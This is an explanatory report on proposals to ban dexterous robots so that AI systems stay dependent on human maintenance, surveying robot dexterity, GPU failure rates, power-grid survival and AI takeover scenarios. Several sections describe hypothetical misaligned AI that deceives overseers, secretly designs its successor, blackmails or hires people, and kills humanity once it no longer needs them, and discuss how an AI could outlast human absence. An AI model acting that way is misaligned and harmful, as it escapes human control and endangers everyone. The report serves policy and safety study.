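# Restricting dexterous robots to slow automation and keep AI dependent on human maintenance

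## The proposal and the robots it concerns

The proposed policy would have governments ban or limit dexterous robots, which can do skilled manual work because they handle varied objects and tools nearly as well as human hands do. A specialised robot, such as a welding arm bolted to a factory floor, does one task or a narrow range of tasks. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs, but its hands may be clumsy. Hardly any robot in 2026 is dexterous by this definition, so the policy would apply mostly to machines that do not exist yet.

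Supporters give two reasons for restricting dexterous robots. The labour argument, which they also call Luddite after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, is that people should keep the manual work that only they can do now. The dependence argument is about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. AI runs on data centres, power lines and networks that people maintain, so a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend) would harm itself by killing or disabling those people. Robots that could do the maintenance instead would remove this deterrent.

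The two arguments apply to somewhat different robots. A robot that folds hotel laundry takes over somebody's work but does not help maintain a data centre. The dependence argument applies directly to a robot that swaps failed servers, even though it might displace few people.

### Where the idea comes from

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes a technology newsletter, laid the groundwork in May 2023 in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. Lee was answering people he calls singularists, who expect the first superintelligent AI to overpower humanity soon after it appears and so focus on giving it the right goals. He objects that intelligence does not supply manpower, infrastructure or natural resources. Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible, but building one took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of workers,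 and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. An AI with a design for a new weapon would need similar help. It would still need people afterwards, because large staffs constantly fix the networks and data centres it runs on. Few if any robots in 2023 could repair an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and people had to repair the robots too.

Lee therefore proposes a policy he calls physicalism (unrelated to the philosophical doctrine), which aims to prevent AI takeover by keeping people in control of the physical world. Much of it is ordinary security. Power plants and pipelines would keep their control computers off the internet, and armies would keep human operators in charge of drones. Lee was reassured by cases like the 2015 hack that cut power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, which utility workers restored within hours by bypassing the computers. The rest is caution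 about new machines such as self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones. Lee thinks society may end up limiting the number of self-driving cars. He asks only that people think carefully before deploying robots, and he saw plenty of time for that because he expected any takeover to need decades.

In a comment under the essay on Understanding AI, one reader went further than Lee and suggested banning humanoid robots and any others that do physical things only people can do now. Responding to Lee's remark about power lines and servers, the commenter predicted that robots would soon manage such jobs. The commenter's first reason for a ban was to keep AI dependent on people ("Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them"). The second was "good old Luddite grounds", since a ban would stabilize the labour market in the short run and later leave people with a more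 fulfilling physical life. The ban would still allow big, clunky robots, which the commenter expected to be enough against any country that built dexterous ones for war. The commenter also thought human-scale robots would be easier to regulate than software, and defended that view against a reader who preferred a rule about on-site operators, but conceded that a ban would have "a huge economic cost" that its benefits might justify. Another reader disliked even Lee's milder version and argued that aligning AI with human wishes would cost far less than holding machines back.

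The third text, Christopher Butler's June 2025 essay *Embodied AI is the red line we cannot cross*, calls for a treaty. It starts from *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which an international arms race ends in human extinction. Butler thinks this outcome depends on an uncontrolled population of robots run by AI, and that this is the part people can prevent. He argues that an AI that can move about the world can replicate in a way people cannot stop. His "AI containment accord" would keep AI out of electrical grids, air traffic control, water systems, weapons, nuclear facilities, satellites and communications. It would also bar AI from aircraft, ships and military vehicles, put civilian self-driving vehicles under new rules, and prohibit giving AI robot bodies. Butler wants strong regulation even for the fixed robots in car plants.

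The commenter's law would restrict machines with dexterous hands, whoever controls them, while Butler's would restrict any machine controlled by an AI, however crude. A dexterous robot that a person operates remotely (teleoperation) would break the commenter's rule but apparently satisfy Butler's, while an AI-run welding arm would do the reverse. Butler also does not use jobs as an argument, although he blames private greed for the danger.

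The literature on the proposal consists of an essay that stops short of a ban, a one-paragraph comment and a personal blog post. There is little related research either. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, put robotics on its 2026 list of neglected areas in AI safety. It draws on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's idea that a lasting takeover requires self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could survive and grow if every human died. It found good technical work on robots, but work connecting that progress to self-sufficiency or catastrophic risk was "almost entirely absent". Most of the evidence for judging a ban therefore comes from roboticists, economists and lawyers who were studying other questions.

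### What dexterity is

Human dexterity, or skill in using the hands, depends more on sensing than on precise muscles. The Robot Report contrasts people with conventional factory robots, which can work with little sensing because their builders know the exact position of every part. Human muscles are imprecise, but people can do precise work because vision, touch and proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are) let the brain correct each movement as it happens.

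Engineers usually break dexterity into several parts. Grip is the ability to hold an object firmly in a useful position. According to comparisons cited in Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an average man can lift 40 kilograms or more off the ground, 20 in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 carries 9 kilograms and the five-fingered Shadow hand carries 4. Touch detects where contact occurs and whether the object is slipping. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand in the same comparison has 17 tactile sensors and one from the Chinese maker Unitree has 94.

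Force control means pressing just hard enough to hold an object or push it into place. It depends on touch, since a camera shows little about how hard a finger is pressing. Degrees of freedom are the number of independent ways a robot's joints can move. The most common robot hand, the parallel-jaw gripper, has two fingers that move together and apart, which gives it one degree of freedom. A human hand has more than twenty. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has roughly 50 actuators (the devices that drive joints) in each hand, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. But more joints do not guarantee more skill. The study notes that Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers and good software.

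A robot needs little manual dexterity to dance. It moves its own body, whose weights and lengths its maker knows, and in a typical routine it touches nothing but the floor. Engineers can rehearse the routine in simulation, and nobody notices if an arm is three centimetres out of place. Handling a fragile part is harder because its weight and stiffness may be unknown, the fingers hide it from the camera, and slightly too much force breaks it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, gives similar reasons why robots are better at moving around than at handling things: a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass, contact forces hardly arise when it moves around, and simulations of movement carry over to reality more reliably. A film of a humanoid running or boxing is therefore poor evidence of how well it can use its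 hands.

### What robots could do by the end of 2026

Humanoid production is small and growing fast, but nobody knows its exact size. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Denain and Rivière put that year's production at roughly 16,000. The federation's count is lower partly because it excludes consumer and military machines. Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary more widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites 19,100 from one research firm and more than 22,000 from another, and Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports nearly 25,000 from a third. A Chinese industry report claims over 40,000 for China alone. Even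 that figure is small compared with the roughly 542,000 ordinary industrial robots that factories installed in 2024.

None of these counts measures dexterity. The federation defines humanoids by their human-like appearance and autonomous operation in places designed for people, without requiring legs or setting any standard for hands. Its secretary general told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate training data. Carmakers had fewer than 100 of them in a plant. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) relays the Chinese report's claim that the sector has moved past small trials into routine deployment, but the only evidence it relays for this is the shipment figure. Shipments show that somebody bought the robots, which is compatible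 with the federation's account that many went to research or generating training data.

The best evidence on robots' skill is a survey by Rivière and Denain, who looked for the most capable robot of any shape at each task. It dates from February 2026, so the leading systems have probably improved since.

| Task | Strongest case | Success rate | Speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed warehouse items | Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm | Over 99% in deployments of this type | Close to human | Routine paid work |
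| Folding towels for laundries | DYNA Robotics | 99% pass quality checks | About 60% of human, on napkins | Paid work for 10 clients |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | Humanoids at the battery maker CATL | 99% | Human | Factory use |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Figure's humanoid | 95% over one hour | About a quarter of human | Laboratory |
| Folding jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | A tenth of human or less | Laboratory |
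| Turning a key in a lock | Physical Intelligence | About 52%, averaged over a set of hard tasks | About a fifth of human | Laboratory, with severe limits |
| Cabling the inside of a desktop computer | No full attempt | None | None | Laboratory, with severe limits |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | A Berkeley robot that positions one type of plank | None for the full task | None | Early research |

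The robots at the top of the table earn money because people have arranged their surroundings to suit them. Vulcan works in a zone without people and calls for help with items it cannot handle. DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels in three months, but towels are uniform. The main ability robots lack is transfer, which means coping with objects and places they did not encounter in training. Rivière and Denain identify it as the main bottleneck. Physical Intelligence has shown some transfer with a robot that folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, but no one has tested transfer for most other household tasks.

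The computer-cabling task matters most for the dependence argument because, like server repair, it involves handling flexible cables in a cramped case with poor visibility. Robots have plugged rigid connectors into exposed ports with a 100% success rate, taking 27 seconds each, and the CATL robots handle connectors on cables that twist and sag, but nobody had shown a robot doing the cabling inside a computer case.

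Small error rates also add up over a job with many steps. If a repair takes 20 steps and the robot cannot recover from a mistake, a 95% success rate per step gives it about a 36% chance of finishing. At 99% the chance is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. Real robots recover from some errors, as Figure's did during its hour of handling parcels, so these figures understate their chances. But they explain why a robot can impress in a short film and still be of little use to a maintenance department. Slowness is less of an obstacle. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does as much as a person would in five hours, compared with a person's eight-hour day.

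Robot prices vary widely. Rivière and Denain list Unitree's G1 humanoid at $13,500, 1X's household robot Neo at $20,000 or $500 a month, and Figure's humanoid at $130,000. They estimate $300,000 to $500,000 for Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads boxes in commercial warehouses. The cheapest of these, the G1, waters plants in their survey but gets water on the leaves and the floor.

The survey does not give the number of hours a robot runs between repairs. The argument that AI would keep needing human maintenance depends on this figure, because robots could keep one another running without people only if they repaired each other faster than they broke down. The closest evidence is indirect, since it covers how well robots did their tasks and includes little about wear in their joints and fingers. A DYNA robot folded napkins for 24 hours with no human intervention. Loki Robotics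 has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for over six months, with people taking control remotely in many unusual cases.

### The dispute over what holds robots back

People disagree about whether the main limit on robot dexterity is hands, touch sensors, training data or control software. The best-known case for touch is Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks is a roboticist formerly at MIT who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He begins by saying that researchers have worked on robot manipulation for more than 65 years and built many hands modelled on the human one, yet no one has made jointed fingers with the strength, robustness and working life that industry needs.

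Companies such as Figure and Tesla now hope to overcome this history with machine learning. They film people doing manual tasks and train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to reproduce the motions. They are encouraged by earlier successes with speech, images and text. Brooks replies that those successes depended on engineers choosing what went into the learning system. Speech recognition, for instance, uses sound-processing methods derived from the work of telephone engineers, who had already worked out which parts of a signal a listener needs. Film of hands does not record force or touch, so if hands rely chiefly on those, more film will not supply what is missing. Brooks calls the belief that humanoids will match human manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has a stake in the matter, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors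 who preferred humanoids, though the humanoid makers have a larger stake in the opposite view.

Some results count against a strict version of his view. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key without force sensing, which an outside roboticist called "a crazy hard precision skill". But the company's success rate on that set of tasks was about 50%. Robots can evidently do some delicate tasks without touch, but it is unclear whether they can do them reliably.

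Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that had controlled real robots in manipulation tasks, and found that the largest typically used about 1% as much as the leading AI models in other fields. The gap is wider if one excludes the compute used to train the language and image models that robot models build on. The largest robot-specific training effort Epoch found took about 10²³ arithmetic operations, while xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, about 5,000 times as many. Epoch left out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it lacked information about them, and its data stop in mid-2025. It still makes a persuasive case that robot models are not limited by a shortage of computing power. Many of the strongest come from laboratories that train far bigger systems and could devote more compute to robots if they knew how to use it. Epoch suspects that scarce data and limited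 hardware are holding robot models back, and warns that progress could be quick once those constraints ease, because the computing power is already there.

Robot data is scarce because someone has to record it, often by steering a robot through the same short action hundreds of times, whereas language models learned from text that people had already written. Optimists point to other sources of data. Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* lists simulation, internet video, film from cameras that people wear and data from deployed robots, and predicts that general manipulation could reach human speed and 90% reliability by the end of 2026. The federation's account of the market that September describes handfuls of robots in car plants, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast.

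Inference Magazine doubts that data and software would be enough. It argues that present robots with perfect control would do more useful work but still not everything people do, because their hands are weak and nearly numb and electric motors perform worse as they get smaller. Developing better artificial skin and muscles requires laboratory work that AI can speed up but not replace, such as testing whether a material survives a month of hard use. One reader replied that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours and then do good work with it, so the hardware must be better than the robots' autonomous performance suggests. The reader's main example was a half-remembered video of a teleoperated robot cleaning a house. But Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who says from experience that operators get no force feedback from the robot's wrists and can do little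 with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. Holson guesses that the resulting precision is 1 to 3 centimetres.

Teleoperation suggests a test. If a practised person can do a repair through a given robot, the robot lacks only control. If the person fails, the fault lies in the robot's hands, its sensors or the link to the operator. The result probably depends on the task, and a person might manage laundry through a robot that could not do wiring in a cramped space.

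Whether control or hands limit dexterity matters for drafting a restriction. If control is the limit, a software update could make robots already in use dexterous, so a law that waited for proof of dexterity would come after the robots had spread. If hands are the limit, dexterous robots will need new parts and production lines, which take time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output of reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the 2025 figure, assuming a design without very dexterous hands. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Reaching more than 15 million would take unusual luck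 and probably simpler hands.

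## How far AI depends on human hands

The dependence argument, which Timothy Lee outlined in his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, has five steps:

1. An AI system runs on computing hardware and stops when the hardware stops.
2. The hardware needs physical upkeep, and so do the power stations, networks and factories behind it.
3. Only people can do all of this upkeep.
4. An AI that killed people or turned them against it would therefore endanger itself.
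5. Dexterous robots could do the upkeep instead, which would free the AI from this danger and leave people less safe.

Nobody disputes that AI needs hardware. The rest of the argument depends on how long that hardware would last unattended, how many people are needed to maintain it, and how an AI would behave if it had this information.

### From the mine to the server

Cotra writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that to multiply without people on today's technology, AI systems would have to extract high-purity quartz from specialised mines, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build giant data centres and the power stations to run them. People drive and repair the machinery at the mines. Even where machines do nearly all the work, the work left for people is scattered around the world. In Cotra and Lee's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026),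 Lee points out that if AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the job that the machines cannot.

Lee suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix the machines. Much of these workers' knowledge is not in any manual. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each understand the settings and faults of particular machines, and Lee thinks that if the whole industry's staff vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production from textbooks. The companies are also hard to replace. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the chip supply chain depends on ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, on TSMC for making and packaging advanced chips, and on a few Korean and American firms for fast memory. The *International AI Safety Report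 2026* estimates that a new chip plant typically takes three to five years to build.

The manual work at a power station depends on its fuel. Una, a power engineer, describes this work in *when the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, a mid-2000s piece for the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, crews look after gas wells and pipelines, and specialists refuel nuclear reactors about every 500 days. Other crews repair the lines that carry the power. During the COVID-19 pandemic, utilities had their office staff, up to 70% of the workforce, work from home, but field crews still had to go out, according to the engineers' association IEEE-USA. This gives a rough idea of how much of a utility's work an AI could do through a computer and how much needs hands.

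In the data centre, technicians replace worn pumps and fans, stop leaks in the cooling pipes, and swap failed processors, cables and power supplies. Software already does much of the diagnosis. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI processors where automation cut the average time to get a faulty machine running again from 56 hours to 5 within six months. The main repair delay was waiting for outside servicing of the processors.

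### How long the processors would last

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and companies keep good records of their faults because one bad GPU can interrupt a training run that uses thousands. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models, covers 54 days of training on about 16,384 GPUs. In that time 148 interruptions came from faulty GPUs and 72 from the fast memory attached to them. If each fault hit a different GPU and the rate stayed constant, then:

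- 220 ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% of GPUs had a fault in 54 days
- 1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = about 9% would have one in a year
- 0.91⁵ = about 62% would still be untouched after five years

Including the rarer kinds of GPU fault in Meta's list changes the estimate slightly, raising the yearly rate to 11% and leaving 56% of GPUs without a fault. The list gives the 148 faults as 30.1% of the 419 unexpected interruptions, but 148 is 35% of 419. The counts add up correctly, so the percentage is probably the mistake. If the percentage is right, the yearly rate is nearer 8%.

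Meta's later figures show a lower rate of GPU faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, in which 155 of 678 interruptions came from memory and 50 from the GPUs' computing circuits. The rate was 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server held eight GPUs, the record covers about 74 days. By the same arithmetic as before, memory and circuit faults would then affect roughly 3% of GPUs a year, leaving 85% unaffected after five years. Another 122 interruptions came from devices plugged into the servers, some of them GPUs. Counting all of these raises the yearly rate to about 5% and lowers the unaffected share to 77%.

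Many faults don't need a repair. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 newer GPUs in Korea over 55 days. Ten of the 17 failures were GPU faults, and for all ten the manufacturer's standard response was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the machine. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs, according to *Leto* (2026). Faults also cluster in a few bad machines, which leaves more GPUs unaffected than if the faults were spread evenly. Three of Lablup's 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times a machine was taken out of use, and Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 cases of corrupted data to seven machines.

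Other evidence suggests the machines are less reliable. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. Over five years, only 30% of the hardware would avoid failure at the lower rate and 5% at the higher. One production study that *Leto* cites found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, so newer chips are not always more reliable. None of these records shows how a GPU ages over five years without maintenance, because people maintained the buildings throughout.

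Yet even 5% of a 100,000-GPU cluster is about 5,000 GPUs, enough to run many copies of a large model. Training a new one would be harder. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-GPU job suffers a failure every 18 minutes and, with conventional methods, spends 10 of those minutes restarting. Their software lets the unaffected groups of GPUs keep training, which raises the share of useful training time from 44% to 80%. The Llama 3 run needed significant human intervention only three times in 54 days, because automation handled the other interruptions. Engineers developed these methods to save money, but they also make AI less dependent on prompt repairs.

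### How long the power would last

The power supply would probably fail long before the processors did. Una estimated how long each part of the North American power system would run if its staff suddenly disappeared. She based the estimates partly on experience in control rooms and partly on asking other engineers. The figure for backup generators comes from Practical Engineering (2022).

| Part of the system | Estimated time without people | What would stop it |
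|---|---|---|
| Coal power station | 12–18 hours | Unanswered alarms or empty coal bunkers |
| Gas power station | 1–3 days | Loss of pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear power station | A few days to a week | A step that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric station | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |
| Most of the US and Canadian grid | Within 24 hours | Failures that spread from station to station |
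| Backup generators at a data centre | 24–48 hours or more | Lack of fuel |

The grid fails sooner than most of its power stations because each failure puts more strain on the rest. The blackout of August 2003 shut down more than 265 power stations within a few hours, even though operators were trying to stop it. The estimates of how long the grid and its power stations would last come from one engineer about twenty years ago, when coal supplied half of US electricity, so they are only a rough guide to a modern grid. There is even less evidence on cooling. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's later job, but people were maintaining the equipment.

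The table is also based on empty control rooms, but an AI that had planned for people's absence might be running them. Una says a coal station has a critical alarm that needs a response every one to three hours on average, and many of the responses are just changes to a setting. Una thinks that with operators and advance warning, the system could split into separate islands and last far longer. Coal stations hold 45–60 days of fuel, which could last six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear stations could run for perhaps a year before refuelling, and hydroelectric ones until an essential part wore out. A data centre with its own solar panels, wind turbines and batteries might need even less help, since such microgrids can supply power with little human control, according to National Geographic.

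The second and third steps of the argument therefore hold, but with a delay. Dependence on human maintenance protects most against an AI that acts hastily. An AI that killed everyone without preparing might lose most of its power within a day or two. One that had prepared might last months or years, and could use the time to build whatever it needed to maintain itself.

### Whether the danger would restrain an AI

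Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to keep running, even if it does not value its own existence, because it cannot pursue the goal once it has stopped. But a goal that a single destructive act would complete gives it no such reason. Lee expects terrorists and criminals to build some AI systems that do exactly what their makers want, and a maker who did not care about surviving would have no use for an AI that cared about its own survival. A misaligned AI might also overestimate its ability to manage without people, or accept being shut down if another system would carry on its goals. In AI 2027, for example, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

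Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. This dependence would give the AI a reason to keep its workers alive, but not to leave them free. It also doesn't rule out smaller catastrophes. Coefficient Giving warns that robots able to assassinate world leaders or run biological laboratories could be catastrophic even if they were far from being a self-maintaining army.

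If an AI killed everyone, repairs would stop, but if it only seized power, people would have to refuse to do them, which is harder. Data centres share the grid with homes and hospitals, so power workers who let the lines decay would hurt other people first. Workers would have to refuse repairs to the data centres themselves, and by then businesses and public services might depend on the AI that runs there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch off a system and still find it impractical because it has no workable alternative. The paper recommends independent backup systems and regular practice in switching to them. A government that relied on AI's dependence on human maintenance would need both, because a threat to withhold repairs is weak if carrying it out would do people too much harm.

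Readers of Lee's essay disagreed about whether people would unite against an AI plot. One wrote on Understanding AI that the first hint of a plot would bring political enemies together. The commenter who proposed the ban was less hopeful, and wanted a rule that the majority could enforce against a minority tempted to break it. Coefficient Giving points out that some people already act on behalf of AI systems because they have formed emotional bonds with them and believe the systems are sentient.

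Lee doubts that an AI could recruit many people, since it has no friends or family and can never meet anyone in person, while a plot would need accomplices who kept a secret for months or years. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he repeated that a rogue AI would lack material resources and added that rival AI models could help people fight it. These are fair objections to the idea of a secret uprising, but routine maintenance needs no secrecy or loyalty. A technician who replaces a power supply is doing an ordinary job and may not know which AI system runs on the server.

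### How many people AI needs

If AI needed only a few people, it would be easier to prevent them from refusing to work. In the debate, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions. She proposes that researchers map the whole supply chain and count the workers, machines and power stations that millions of AI systems require. They would then estimate how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time.

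Nobody has produced such a count. For comparison, *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of workers vital to the basic functioning of American society at up to about 45 million. Of these, 28 million work in agriculture and healthcare, so most of them feed or care for people rather than maintain machines. Some would still count towards Cotra's number, because the people who maintain the machines have to eat. But the American figure leaves out workers in Taiwan's chip plants and in mines abroad. The comparison makes an estimate of tens of millions believable but cannot confirm that estimate.

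Cotra cares about how many workers AI needs because each drop in that number changes the kind of takeover people should worry about. If AI needs tens of millions of workers in many countries, it needs something like a functioning society. If it needs a thousand, it could rely on a small group that it had coerced or that had joined it willingly. Specialised robots could greatly reduce the number without any dexterous robot, since each machine that does 95% of a job cuts the number of people needed for it, and a regulator who tracked only humanoid sales would miss this reduction.

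Cotra asked Lee to imagine unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces and carrying out an AI's instructions. Lee thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, although he hoped nobody would put up with it. He thought it would take tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand. If he is right, expert technicians such as Taiwan's chip workers will lose their special leverage over AI well before ordinary workers do, because AI will still need people's physical labor after it no longer needs their knowledge.

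### When AI might stop needing people

When the number reaches zero, AI is self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Her full definition requires the AI systems to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. To do that, they would have to repair what they have, build more of it, find new materials when old sources run out, and protect themselves against events such as geomagnetic storms.

Whether an AI meets the definition also depends on what people have built and deployed. An AI that could run a power station through robots is not self-sufficient if people still do the physical work there and no robots are available. A restriction on robots could therefore delay self-sufficiency even after AI had become clever enough for it. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, but one of her reasons is that the industry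 is lightly regulated, which would no longer be true under a well-enforced ban.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. They disagree mostly about robots and only a little about how intelligent AI will become.

Lee expects any physical technology to take longer than its promoters think. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoids will need 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines. Repair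 worries him more than manufacturing, because a human body can work for decades, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. He also thinks companies will usually prefer a cheap specialised robot working beside a person to a humanoid that does the whole job.

Cotra suspects that robots' control software limits them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful, and the question would be how fast factories could make more. She expects strong commercial pressure to automate chip production, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. In reply to Lee's point about unwritten knowledge, she argues that companies will train AI on tasks that depend on it because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out an unfamiliar task from textbooks and trial and error. She also allows for a radically new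 technology, perhaps based on biology, that would bypass robots.

If output doubled every year from Denain and Rivière's figure of 16,000 humanoids for 2025, about 33 million would have been made by the end of 2035, which is within the range of Cotra's guess about how many people AI needs today. This rough comparison assumes that every robot could replace a person and that none wore out in eleven years. Lee's concern about repair applies to the second assumption. If robots lasted two years on average, most of the 33 million would still work, because about half would have been made in the final year. If they lasted a week, hardly any would. The number of working robots therefore depends heavily on how long they last up to a year or two, and much less beyond that.

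Both say they would watch the number, quality and cost of humanoids. Lee said a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. The jump in shipments in the first half of 2026 is some evidence against him. But he had cheap and reliable robots in mind, and we can learn little from the jump about whether the new ones could keep a power station running.

### Robots in AI 2027

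The *AI 2027* scenario describes how people might choose to end AI's dependence on them. In the version where the arms race continues, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but it makes itself useful to politicians instead because people could probably still "pull the plug". In 2028 the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, where Agent-5 directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. By the end of that year the factories make a million robots a month.

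The two countries' AI systems then agree on a joint successor, which seems to wait longer than it needs to before attacking people. By late 2029 the robot economy can do almost everything, and only a few niche industries still have anything to sell it. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to the successor's expansion, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. The short summary of AI 2027 also puts the robots first, calling this stage "Fast robot buildup and bioweapon".

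The order of events supports the dependence argument, because the AI leaves people alive while it needs them. But AI 2027 is less encouraging about a ban on dexterous robots. It gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control, and the large robot build-up comes after that. By then politicians are taking Agent-5's advice, and each government fears the other's weapons. The ban would be an obvious rule for the special zones to waive. To work in this scenario, it would have to survive pressure from an AI that is better at politics than anyone defending it.

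The speed of the build-up is doubtful. In the scenario, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, at the end of 2028. That is at least four times the output that Denain and Rivière think humanoid makers could clearly reach two years later. The two estimates do not directly contradict each other, because the scenario assumes superintelligent designers, an economy converted as if for war, and robots of many kinds, not just humanoids. But anyone who doubts those assumptions should expect AI to need people for longer than it does in the scenario.

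### Whether AI should arrive before the robots

Some people in online discussions of AI safety have used the dependence argument to claim that advanced AI is safer if it arrives before capable robots. A superintelligent AI would have to work through people if there were few robots, but if robots and autonomous weapons were widespread, it could take them over, and in a war it might already be running them. Proponents worry that pausing AI research while work on robots continued would make things worse, because AI would then become dangerous after the robots had spread.

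A ban on dexterous robots is one way to get the preferred order, with advanced AI first and dexterous robots later, without speeding up AI. Its value would depend on how long the gap lasted and whether people used the time to find and correct misaligned systems. The gap might be short, because advanced AI would help design robots and the factories that build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that human-level AI and dexterous robots together could mine materials, assemble more robots, and build power stations and chip factories with hardly any human labour. But it predicts a relatively gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. A restriction would be most effective during this early period, while the work still needs many people to cooperate and a government could stop it by inspecting factories.

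The sequencing argument is weaker as a reason to speed up AI. Getting AI sooner leaves less time to learn how to align it, and a misaligned AI that arrives early can still persuade people to build its robots, as Agent-5 does. Slowing both technologies would keep AI ahead of robots and allow more time. The comparison between AI now and AI later in a world full of robots omits this option and assumes that nobody can restrain progress in robotics. Supporters of a ban reject that assumption, so the sequencing argument gives them a reason to restrict robots but not to oppose a pause in AI.

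## How AI could manage without dexterous robots

A ban on dexterous robots would keep AI dependent on people only if AI had no other way to get its physical work done. It might hire or coerce people, rely on specialised robots, or develop new machines based on biology. It might also seize power without killing anyone, and so keep its human workforce. Most people who have described these possibilities were writing about AI takeover in general, so the effect of a ban on each one must be inferred.

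### People who take instructions from an AI

An AI that can earn money can hire people. One reader of Lee's essay in Understanding AI pointed out that anyone can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. The reader expected "extreme economic pressure" against a law stopping AI from spending money, and said an AI could also resort to blackmail. Another reader thought an AI would not need loyal accomplices, because warehouse workers already follow packing instructions from a computer and drivers follow directions from a map service.

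A market for such work has existed since February 2026, when the website RentAHuman began letting AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hire people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that helped run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

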